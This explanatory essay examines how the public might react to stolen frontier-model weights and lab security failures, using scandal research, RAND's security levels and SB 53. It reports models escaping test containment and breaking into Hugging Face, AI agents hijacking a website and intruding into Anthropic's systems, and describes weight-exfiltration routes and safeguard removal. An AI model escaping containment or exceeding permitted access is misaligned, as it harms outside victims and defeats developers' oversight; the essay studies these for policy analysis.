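# Stolen AI model weights and security failures at frontier labs as potential public scandals

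## Model weights, lab security failures and what makes a scandal

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of a fixed scheme of calculations (its architecture) and a very large set of weights, which determine what the calculations produce. Training starts with weights that produce gibberish and adjusts them, on thousands of specialised chips, until the model writes, codes and reasons well. Anyone who has the file of trained weights can run the model and alter it.

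Some companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most frontier labs, the companies that train AI at or near the most capable level of the day, keep their best weights secret. How the public would react to a theft of these weights, or to another serious security failure at a lab, is a question about politics and news as much as about computers, and most of the relevant theory comes from research on scandals and disasters.

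### What a thief would have

When someone copies a model's weights, the lab keeps its file, its products go on working and its customers notice nothing. The copy performs exactly as the original does, because a model is only its numbers and the procedure for applying them. In a report on securing weights, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explained why they deserve more protection than a lab's other secrets. A rival building an equivalent model needs training data, know-how and enormous computing power; training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. An attacker who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running models of that generation at under half a cent for about every 750 words.

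Nobody can undo the theft of model weights. A company can cancel a password or patch a program, but it cannot delete a file from a thief's computer, and anyone with a copy can make more. RAND counted one certain case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had been "irreversibly leaked".

The simplest use of a stolen model is to run it where the lab can't monitor it. Labs watch how customers use their models and close the accounts of those who misuse them, but they can't do this with a thief's private copy. A thief could also remove the safeguards, because labs train models to refuse requests such as help with a cyberattack, and further training can reverse this. Or the thief could study the file for clues to how the lab built the model, or for weaknesses that would work equally well against the version on sale. A stolen model doesn't get the lab's later improvements,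 however, and serving a large model to many users takes a great many chips, which a state can get more easily than a criminal gang can.

### Five kinds of lapse

Weight theft is only one way for a lab to fail, and the public may not treat the others alike.

- Theft by a state or criminal group: outsiders break in, copy the unpublished weights and keep them for their own use.
- Theft by an insider: an employee or contractor with access to the weights carries them out.
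- Public leak: somebody releases the weights or other secrets without permission and anyone can have them, as happened with Meta's LLaMA model in 2023.
- Intrusion into other company data: attackers reach customer records, messages or source code but not the weights.
- Containment failure: a model under test gets out of its closed environment and acts on outside systems, as models from OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

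A company can present itself as the victim when someone steals its model weights, but that claim is much weaker when its own model carried out the break-in during one of the company's own tests.

Distillation is not on the list, though politicians and journalists often call it theft. A developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model, and the student picks up many of the teacher's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. OpenAI and Google made similar disclosures that month. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an opinion article in favour of sanctions, quotes the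 security executive Dmitri Alperovitch on "theft via distillation".

Unlike someone who steals weights, a distiller never holds the teacher's file, has to train its own model, and ends up with an imitation whose quality outsiders find hard to measure. RAND still included distillation among its routes of attack, because it was concerned about mimicry of the weights as well as copying. Distillation is also less clearly wrong in the eyes of the public. Just Security concedes that the American labs trained their own models on material scraped from the internet, so a lab that complains about others learning from its output is open to the charge of hypocrisy. Some of that criticism would probably carry over to a real theft of weights.

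### Attackers and defences

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker could get a lab's weights. Some are ordinary, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribery, extortion, placing a spy as a job candidate, armed break-in and military takeover. Even a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level to match each class.

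| Security level | Attackers that a system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try everyone at random |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or opportunistic effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers |

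Each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The levels address insider threats only from SL3 up, and RAND warned that insiders are among the biggest risks to any lab that has stopped at SL2. The experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed much more about the strongest ones. Given the state of the industry in 2024, the researchers concluded that adequate protection would require investments "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be" if AI improved rapidly.

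These levels also affect how much blame a lab would face. A lab that lost its weights to an amateur would look negligent, but one that lost them to a great power's best intelligence service could reply that nobody was safe and cite RAND's own list of heavily defended victims, which includes American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. It is also unclear which rule the lab would have broken. RAND described its levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Several labs had by then published voluntary policies committing them to match their security to the dangers of their models, though without concrete plans for the security measures. Breaking such a commitment may be the clearest offence that anyone can accuse a lab of.

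### What turns a lapse into a scandal

A scandal starts when somebody discloses that a person or organisation has broken a norm. It also needs a culprit people can blame and a public that disapproves. In *Hidden Traps*, the German media scholar Hans Mathias Kepplinger (2018) lists more features. The event damages property, people or the environment, and it results from human decisions rather than nature or chance. Those responsible acted selfishly, against the norms of their time and country, and could have done otherwise. The media cover the event intensively and mostly agree about it. The public holds the culprit guilty, which means it expects repentance and a painful consequence, such as a resignation.

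The theft of model weights meets some conditions on this list better than others. It certainly harms property, but that property belongs to the lab, which the scandal would need as its culprit. Critics could easily accuse the lab of selfishness if it had skimped on security to release products sooner. The lab's defenders would dispute whether it could have prevented the theft.

Most wrongdoing never becomes a scandal. Kepplinger reports a study of 22 German regions in 1998, where local journalists and representatives of competing organisations knew of 2,015 violations of values or norms. The media covered more than 80 per cent of them, and by his estimate about 10 per cent became scandals. The researchers looked closely at 48 cases. The press denounced the conduct in 37 of these, which led to public outrage in 15 and no public response in 22. It reported the other 11 without denouncing anyone.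 Coverage averaged 86 articles for each case that caused outrage and 65 for each denounced case that did not, so heavy coverage did not guarantee a scandal. The cases were local and hand-picked, and the researchers judged outrage by asking 224 people involved in them, who may have misremembered or had reasons to exaggerate or downplay it. Still, the gap between 80 and 10 per cent is wide enough to remain even if the figures are well off.

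Some accusations fail because they turn into what Kepplinger calls a mediated conflict, in which two camps offer rival versions and argue over blame. In a scandal, the media quickly agree on the cause and the culprit, and only the punishment remains open. He compares two German presidents. Johannes Rau faced claims in 1999 that a state-owned bank had paid for his travel and a birthday party with 1,500 guests; 14 per cent of articles were negative, 8 per cent were positive, and he stayed in office. Christian Wulff faced claims in 2011 about a cheap loan from a friend; 41 per cent were negative, 2 per cent were positive, and he resigned, though a court later acquitted him of corruption. Kepplinger judges that Rau's affair involved more money and a closer link to his government. Wulff had also left a threatening message on an editor's voicemail to hold off further accusations, and news of it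 revived a fading story. This is a small example of the cover-up effect, in which trying to hide or suppress a lapse does more damage than the lapse itself.

According to The Conversation's *Staying in grace*, a scandal is likely only if the most powerful audiences are willing to act on the offence. For an AI lab, those audiences would presumably include legislators and security officials, who might be furious about a theft that most voters had barely noticed.

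### Attention and how it fades

Outrage also depends on what else people are worried about. Political scientists use the word salience for how much an issue is on people's minds, which differs from what they say when a pollster raises it. They usually measure salience with an open question, asked by Gallup since the 1940s, about the most important problem facing the country. *On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien, 2003) showed that the answers reflect both how important people consider an issue and how much of a problem they think it is. In its simplest form, Wlezien's model multiplies the weight a person gives an issue by the distance between what the person wants and what policy delivers (b × |S − Q|). The person names the issue with the highest product. An issue can therefore drop out of the answers because another got worse, even if people care about it as much as before. In American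 polls from 1973 to 2000, people named the economy more often when economic indicators weakened, which fits the model. A voter could thus sincerely tell a pollster that stolen AI models are alarming and never mention them unprompted.

A single event sometimes lifts an issue above all its rivals. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984, after interviewing people who made health and transport policy in Washington. He observed that problems often need "a little push", which may come from a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's own experience. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland narrowed the idea by studying earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His definition, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes in full, covers sudden, relatively rare events that do harm or reveal "the possibility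 of future harms", concentrate the harm on a place or community, and become known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. He calls these potential focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will draw.

Under this definition, unlike Kepplinger's, a theft of weights could qualify before it harmed anyone. But it may lack the qualities that attract news coverage, which Birkland (2019), in the conference draft *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, identifies as vivid images and "highly tangible and sympathetic victims". The *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill of 1989 produced images of oil-covered animals in the Alaskan wilderness, and DeLeo and colleagues credit it with breaking a long deadlock in Congress and leading to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Attention does not always lead to legislation. They note that school shootings in the United States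 dominate the agenda but seldom change policy, and they cite research finding that a single event tends to achieve little until experience of similar events accumulates. Birkland's definition also doesn't cover everything that can seize attention. COVID-19 took over the agenda of Congress and the press, although it was neither sudden nor unexpected to experts and so did not meet the definition.

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the American economist Anthony Downs (1972) proposed that public concern over most domestic problems passes through an issue-attention cycle of five stages, which vary in length but almost always come in the same order. In the pre-problem stage, the bad condition already exists and alarms some experts, but the public pays little attention. In the second stage, alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, a dramatic event alerts the public, which believes that leaders can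 solve the problem soon. People then realise the cost of significant progress, including the sacrifices it would require from groups who benefit from things as they are. In the fourth stage, intense interest gradually declines as some people lose heart, some push away thoughts that threaten them and others get bored, and by then a newer issue is usually in its own stage of alarm. In the final, post-problem stage, the issue enters a "twilight realm" with occasional flickers of interest.

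The last stage differs from the first because agencies and laws created during the alarm usually survive it. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was created as part of the War on Poverty and outlived the public's interest in it. Problems that have been through the cycle also keep a higher average level of attention than problems the public has not yet discovered. Birkland is even more hopeful, since in his account an event can lead to lasting change in institutions and attitudes.

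Downs thought that only some problems fade like this, and that they tend to share three characteristics. A minority suffers from the problem much more than most people do. The suffering comes from arrangements that bring significant benefits to a majority or to a powerful few. And the problem has no "intrinsically exciting qualities", or has lost them. Gabrielle Simonpoli (2023), in a student guide to Downs for the London School of Economics, stresses his reason for the third characteristic, that much of the public consumes news as entertainment, so dull problems lose out to livelier ones. She adds that it helps if the problem has a small group of villains, whom the majority can press to change without having to change itself.

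Most of this applies closely to AI security. Hardly anyone suffers from a theft at first. The haste that leads labs to neglect security also brings new products to users and revenue to the companies. There is nothing to film when a file is copied, although spies and a rival power would add some drama. The availability of villains does favour a lasting scandal, because the frontier labs are few, rich and easy to name.

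### A harm without a face

In Downs's cycle, conditions are usually at their worst before the public takes notice. With stolen weights, almost all the damage is still to come when the news breaks, and it may never happen. The first reports would describe a copied file, with no oiled seabirds or bereaved families to show. The thief might run the model quietly for commercial gain, fail to make much use of it, or hand it to people who kill with it. If harm does follow, it could be hard to prove that it came from the stolen copy, because a criminal or a government might have managed the same thing with an open-weight model.

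## Three predictions of how the public would react

Few people have written about how the public would react to the theft of a frontier model. Many more have argued about "warning shots", the AI safety term for events that do limited harm but make a much worse danger clear, and they disagree about what qualifies. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* counts only public displays of misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its makers didn't intend, so a theft by human spies would not qualify. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an essay from 2026, counts events that could persuade people who are waiting for more evidence that AI is dangerous, and a theft might do that.

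Three predictions about how the public would react to a stolen model or a similar security failure follow from this argument and from research on scandals and data breaches. The first is that the story would fade, the second is that it would last, and the third is that it would last as a dispute about something else.

### The story would fade

One prediction is that the public would forget a theft because people are used to hearing about stolen data. *Combating breach fatigue* (Chen et al., 2018) analyzes more than 18,000 tweets about a 2015 breach at the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, which affected 21.5 million people. It models the public response on the five stages of grief, which end in acceptance. AI models don't belong to the public, so most people would have less to grieve over if one were stolen.

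Bryant surveyed 99 adults for *The Silent Epidemic*, a dissertation at Temple University, and concluded that fatigue reflects practical uncertainty more than indifference. Heavy internet users and people with high security awareness were slightly more likely to ignore breach notices. The sample was small, but if Bryant is right, public attention to stolen model weights is more likely to fade, because a breach notice at least tells people to change a password, while news of a stolen model gives them nothing to do. Officials can still lose their jobs when the public is tired of breaches, as when the director of the personnel agency resigned within weeks of the 2015 disclosures.

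Copying a model's weights also doesn't disrupt the public's daily life. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* compares two cyberattacks and concludes that visible disruption matters more than technical sophistication. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021 criminals got into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, and drivers queued and bought fuel in a panic. Distance may explain part of the difference, since for American audiences the blackout was abroad and the fuel shortage was at home.

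People would also have trouble agreeing on what had happened. A comment under *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who was reacting to the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 and called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, a warning shot comes before anything terrible has happened, so a sceptic can dismiss it as a minor bug. After a theft, the sceptic could suggest that the thief lacks the chips to use the model, or that open-weight models are nearly as good.

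Even incidents with real victims have gone almost unnoticed. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and take hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) considers this the biggest warning shot up to that point and "wildly under-reported". It drew far less attention than the containment failures of July 2026, and Digital Spirits suspects this was partly because the labs told the world that the July incidents mattered. A lab that had lost its weights would have good reason to disclose the loss quietly. Even the July incidents may not have held attention for long. In August, thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* relayed a reporter's note that the July break-in had "not really" come up when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited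 Congress.

### Soares and the lesson of COVID-19

The best-known case that a warning shot would achieve little came from Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Soares recalled advising colleagues in early 2021 to "do everything you can to make the government sane around biorisk" as practice for AI. The test was whether the world could ban gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more infectious or deadly.

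Soares argued that if governments could not ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic had killed millions and cost trillions of dollars, they would not manage AI either. By his account, the research had hardly any economic interest behind it, only public grants and a few scientists who thought it was interesting. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is "murkier and more abstract". Campaigners for the ban had achieved "approximately nothing".

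Soares allowed that AI might need only modest help from governments, or that the people giving good advice might be more senior by the time it matters. He had some sympathy for the second possibility, but asked why the voices of reason would be so much louder in 2041 than in 2021.

Replies to Soares's post on the forum LessWrong attacked different steps of the argument. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that a government can be bad at one task and good at a harder one, so COVID-19 is "not overwhelmingly strong evidence". He put the remaining hope at perhaps 10 per cent. Others cited successes such as the repair of the Y2K computer bug, the ban on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Kaj Sotala recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that "things are easy to ban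 as long as nobody really wants to have them", which is discouraging for anyone hoping to restrict AI. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, answered that the list of successes missed the point because AI demands more than any government has ever managed, and governments fell short of their own past record with COVID-19.

The safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah thought Soares had the wrong audience in mind. They hoped a warning shot would change what AI companies do, whatever governments did.

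Nearly all of this concerns law. The pandemic dominated the news and touched almost everyone, so it cannot show that the public would ignore a stolen model. At most, it shows that an issue can get enormous attention without leading to the rule that experts wanted. One reply to Soares suggests why. The Biden administration's Build Back Better plan originally included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but the money was dropped during negotiations, which the commenter blamed on a lack of effort to build grassroots support. Few people were pressing for that funding, even after living through the pandemic.

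### The story would last

COVID-19 also lacked an agreed culprit. In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (June 2022), the pseudonymous writer lc argues that pandemics look like acts of nature and the failures around them are "boring institutional failures", while a reactor accident gives the public an industry to blame. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 "didn't even conclusively kill any particular person", but lc argues that it led to regulation so heavy that new American plants stopped making economic sense. AI's likely culprits are already unpopular; lc calls Google and Facebook "established punching bags". lc expects the response to resemble the one to the attacks of 11 September 2001, with new agencies, bigger intelligence budgets and some expensive mistakes.

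Three Mile Island is this side's best example, because public alarm lasted even though the accident had no death toll. But it is weaker evidence than lc suggests, since American utilities had begun cancelling reactors several years earlier, as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. One commenter thought the anti-nuclear lobby had been much bigger than any lobby for pandemic preparedness. They expected strong regulation after a large AI disaster but not after a small one, and thought small ones were more likely. lc's own scenario was a disaster with millions of deaths, which is very different from the theft of model weights. Bensinger objected here too, and thought it just as plausible that a disaster would speed up AI.

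The sociologist John B. Thompson's *Political Scandal* (2000) explains how a story can keep going when nobody has been hurt. The book treats scandals as events that the media help to make; in the words of a review in Times Higher Education, they "do not just happen". After someone discloses an offence, the accused denies it or hides evidence, and then the denial turns out to be false. Thompson calls such acts second-order transgressions. They account for the cover-up effect, since lying to investigators may be more serious than whatever the lie concealed. Each false statement also gives reporters something new to cover, so the story doesn't depend on the first day's facts.

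Watergate is the standard case. Burglars broke into the Democratic Party's offices in June 1972. Nobody died, but President Nixon resigned more than two years later, in August 1974, after a tape showed him approving a plan to obstruct the FBI. *Political Scandal and the Politics of Exposure* notes that the phrase "smoking gun" for decisive proof comes from the affair, and that exposure is itself shaped by politics, as opponents and allies fight over what counts as proof.

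A lab could follow the same path after a theft. It might wait weeks before telling anyone, assure a congressional committee that the thieves got nothing important, and then be contradicted by an employee with the internal messages. The lab would lose the sympathy a burglary victim gets. A similar sequence, without the lying, has already fed one story. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 25*, records that OpenAI disclosed earlier containment failures on 20 July 2026 and admitted the Hugging Face break-in a day later, and that an employee then told *TIME* that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

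The cover-up effect is easy to overrate. The Forward's *The Cover-up and the Crime* disputes the Washington saying that the cover-up is always worse than the crime. The cover-ups everyone remembers are also a biased sample, because they are the ones that failed. Watergate centred on a president, and the opposition party controlled Congress and could issue subpoenas. A company does not face voters, though its executives can be made to testify.

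Several people expected the July 2026 escapes to bring lasting pressure. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) collected reactions for *Fortune* the day after OpenAI's admission. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thought the incident should be "a wake-up call to take loss of control seriously". Peter Wallich, formerly of the British government's AI Security Institute, called it "a clear warning shot". Connor Leahy, of the campaign group Control AI, said people in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit". The security researcher Jake Williams, who suspected a plain control failure in OpenAI's testing, called it a "total loss of trust moment".

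Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge was more careful. He doubted that the incident would bring regulation by itself, and expected it to be one of several shocks. The previous one was Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that it alarmed officials that spring. His view fits research on focusing events, which finds that a single event tends to achieve little until similar ones accumulate. Most of the people making these predictions work on AI risk and had been waiting for such a moment. They mainly described the mood of officials, which can shift without the public noticing.

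### The story would turn into a quarrel about something else

A theft of weights, unlike an escape, involves a thief whom the public can blame. If the thief is China, the story has a familiar villain from the start. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* applies this reasoning to an adversary that uses AI to attack infrastructure. It predicts that in the middle of a larger crisis, "that external rival will absorb the backlash" and the technology will avoid it. The essay lists 16 other kinds of event that might serve as warnings, but does not include the theft of a model by a foreign state.

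Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most influential case for seeing such a theft as espionage in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that AI secrets will soon be the United States' most important defence secrets, and that labs guard them about as well as an ordinary start-up would. If an adversary stole a model able to automate AI research, he writes, it could catch up at once, and both countries would then race with no time left for safety. The essay also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumes that American labs are already "fully penetrated" and that China downloads their research every night.

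Aschenbrenner expects the reaction to come from officials and gives voters no part in it. He predicts that the loss of key secrets will be "the national security establishment's single greatest regret before the decade is out", and that the government will eventually find the situation unbearable and order a crackdown. He also accuses most of the labs of refusing to put the national interest first, so an argument about China can still lead to strict security rules for American companies.

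AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes a theft in more detail. In February 2027, Chinese spies and hackers use an insider's credentials to copy Agent-2, the best model at a fictional American lab called OpenBrain, in under two hours. A monitoring system detects the transfer and the company tells the White House. The president adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and authorises cyberattacks on the Chinese lab, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. The scenario contains no public reaction. A later scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, also has China steal a model and the White House send in military and intelligence personnel.

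In AI 2027, public outrage comes eight months after the theft, when a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo in which OpenBrain's researchers worry that their newest model is working against them. The paper runs the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". A "massive backlash" follows, Congress issues subpoenas, and 20 per cent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The scenario therefore treats the theft as a matter between governments and the control failure as the public scandal. It is a guess by a few well-informed people, written to be concrete, and it shows what they found plausible rather than how voters behave.

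Critics think the espionage reading helps create the rivalry it describes. *Against Aschenbrenner* calls Aschenbrenner's narrative "performative" and adopts the scholar Nathan Sears's claim that humanity has failed to deal with threats to its existence because concerns about national security prevailed over concerns about shared danger.

Public debate can move away from a security failure even when no espionage is involved. The July 2026 escape had no foreign attacker, but discussion still turned to China within days. Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models broke into, had used a Chinese open-weight model in its defence because American models kept refusing to help with work that looked like hacking. Kahn and Forlini reported that Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University concluded that the United States should support competitive open models of its own, while Robert Trager of Oxford expected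 governments to restrict open models instead. Neither point has much to do with how OpenAI ran its tests. Kate Klonick, a law professor, wrote in Lawfare that admitting that a model is dangerously capable also advertises it. Critics then argue about hype, and the security failure becomes a side issue.

Party loyalty is the diversion with the least evidence so far. lc expected politicians to compete to condemn Big Tech most visibly and to claim they had predicted the disaster, and expected journalists to spin the story to suit their own politics. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic of a strategy "based on fearmongering", so a partisan argument was available. But in the first weeks after the July escape, members of both parties demanded answers, including a Texas Democrat in Congress and 15 Republican state attorneys general.

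### Four questions that divide the predictions

**Would the public find out?** In AI 2027, the spies, the company and the White House all know about the theft, and nobody announces it. A real thief who wanted to use a model would also keep quiet, so disclosure would depend on the lab, the government or an insider. Who disclosed the theft, and when, would affect the public's reaction. The story would be more likely to fade if the lab announced the theft promptly. If an employee leaked it a year later, reporters would have a cover-up to report as well as the theft.

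A scandal can hold public attention without casualties. Watergate did so because new evidence kept appearing and a president's job was at stake. Three Mile Island did so because people were afraid, cameras could film the plant, and a movement was ready to march. The useful comparisons for a stolen model are lapses that killed nobody. Tracking public attention to them for months, not just the first week, would help show whether blame and new revelations are enough to sustain it.

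Whether the argument stayed on security would depend heavily on who was blamed first. If officials named China on the second day, the lab would look like a victim of espionage. A weak password or a warning that managers ignored would focus coverage on the lab. A long delay in identifying the thief might do the same, because reporters would have only the lab to question.

**Would attention change opinion or law?** Attention, opinion and law don't always change together. In AI 2027, most Americans disapprove of OpenBrain months before the memo leaks, so the scandal mainly makes an existing dislike more urgent. The government then takes a share in running the company, and the new oversight committee hears the case for shutting the model off but votes 6–4 to keep using it.

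## Whether the public would find out about a theft

A theft of model weights can become a scandal only if somebody notices it and tells the public. A lab can announce a break-in without knowing who was behind it, but the thief's identity often affects whether anyone wants to announce it. Several kinds of lapse have already been detected, attributed and disclosed, some of them slowly.

### Known cases

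None of the incidents in the table is a confirmed theft of a frontier lab's unpublished weights. They involve lesser secrets, customer records, a model's answers or, in one case, a model that misbehaved. But they are the best evidence on how long such news takes to come out and who reveals it. The New York Times broke one of the stories and Reuters another, while companies, prosecutors and a security start-up disclosed most of the rest.

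| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned | Who revealed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google engineer Linwei Ding copies AI trade secrets | May 2022 to May 2023 | March 2024 | US prosecutors | A jury convicted him in January 2026 |
| Hacker enters OpenAI's internal forum | Early 2023 | July 2024 | The New York Times | No known arrest |
| Chinese firms distil American models | Signs from 2024 | January 2025, with details in February 2026 | A White House adviser, then the labs | Warning from US agencies in September 2026 |
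| Engineer allegedly takes secrets from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company | July 2025 | August 2025 | xAI, by suing him | A second lawsuit, against OpenAI |
| Breach at Mixpanel, an OpenAI supplier | November 2025 | November 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI notified customers and dropped the supplier |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | May 2026 | September 2026 | Reuters | California's reporting law did not apply |
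| Cathedral enters Anthropic's business systems | 2026 | October 2026 | Cathedral, a security start-up | Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion |
| OpenAI engineer allegedly hides a recording device | 2026 | October 2026 | News of the arrest | The engineer pleaded not guilty |

The delays run from a few weeks to more than a year. The true average is probably longer, because the list can't include incidents that are still secret.

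### Noticing the theft

To notice a theft, a lab has to catch the copying, through an unusual transfer, login or device. Ding evaded Google's monitoring for about a year. According to US prosecutors, he pasted confidential material about the company's AI chips and data centres into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Google found the uploads at the end of 2023, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own start-up. A thief who drew less attention to himself might have gone undetected for longer.

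The weights of a large model are harder to smuggle out than documents because they take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, and a transfer that large should stand out. But the strongest attackers on RAND's scale may be able to disguise the transfer or tamper with the monitoring.

Cathedral said its AI agents entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic said the intrusion exposed some customer contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. It also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules for outside researchers, which Cathedral disputed. Business systems are a much easier target than the servers that hold the weights, so the episode doesn't show that a thief could have taken a model. Cathedral publicized the intrusion because it wanted credit,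 which a spy would not want.

After the arrest of the OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026, TechSpot reported that the company had seen no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. This is reassuring only to the extent that the company's monitoring works, because a lab that had missed a theft would also see no sign of one.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts how, in July 2026, Hugging Face noticed a break-in by OpenAI's models and stopped it without OpenAI's help. OpenAI took several more days to realise that the attack had come from one of its tests. A theft of weights from a lab's own servers usually has no victim outside the lab who could notice and report it.

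An undetected theft could still come to light later if the thief sold access to the model or posted the weights online. A rival lab that quietly built on the stolen weights would be harder to catch. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then still at the White House, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. If a foreign model behaves like an American one, outsiders can't easily tell whether its makers stole the weights, trained on the American model's answers or developed it independently.

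### Working out who did it

Attribution, which means establishing who was responsible, is easiest with insiders. Ding used accounts that belonged to him. xAI knew whom to sue.

The public took longer to learn about distillation, even though the labs had records of every exchange on their own servers. Just Security describes commercial proxy services that sat between the Chinese companies and the American models. One of them ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation with unrelated requests, and when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones appeared within hours. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI. The labs made detailed accusations in February 2026. That September, about two years after the first signs, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency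 CISA attributed campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok to six China-based firms, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A thief who broke in only once to steal the weights would leave investigators much less evidence.

Hugging Face reported on 16 July that a "malicious dataset" had got into its software and that the attack fitted the pattern of an autonomous AI agent, but it couldn't name the attacker. The public learned whose agent it was because OpenAI came forward, which a foreign state would not have done. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, to imagine that a foreign state had carried out the attack. He expected the government to give the attackers an official designation, and indictments or sanctions to follow eventually.

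### What the law requires

Data breach laws protect personal information. OpenAI told customers about the Mixpanel breach in November 2025 because it exposed names and email addresses. Model weights are not customer data, so a company could have its most valuable model stolen without having to notify anyone. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have written rules for AI incidents, but most only partly cover the theft of weights.

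**California.** Senate Bill 53, or SB 53, came into force on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives four kinds of incident:

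- unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident where the model does one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
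- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

A theft of weights therefore counts as a "critical safety incident" only when someone gets hurt. Stealing a model worth several billion dollars wouldn't fall under the second category, which requires the model itself to have done something. The law requires faster reporting, within 24 hours, when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But that rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so on a plain reading, a lab wouldn't have to warn anyone that a theft might injure people until it had already injured someone.

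The 15 days can also start long after the theft. Suppose criminals copy a model in March and use it in November to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. The 15 days start when the lab discovers that the theft led to the death, and they never start if nobody makes the connection.

Incident reports sent to the state are exempt from California's public records law, though officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information. The first is due to the legislature on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Johnson (2025) pointed out in the news site CalMatters that, because the information is anonymised, the public would not learn which models were involved.

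The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 physically injured nobody, so it didn't fall under the two categories of California's AI safety law that depend on injury, and the damage was far below the catastrophic threshold. KQED also concluded that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. However, that exclusion appears only in the fourth category and covers tests designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI's test measured hacking ability. A lawyer could have argued that the models had deceived their developer to get out and that the exclusion didn't apply. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state instead considered the incident below the reporting threshold.

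The statute explicitly covers stolen weights but requires an injury, so a theft that hurt nobody would even more clearly fall outside it.

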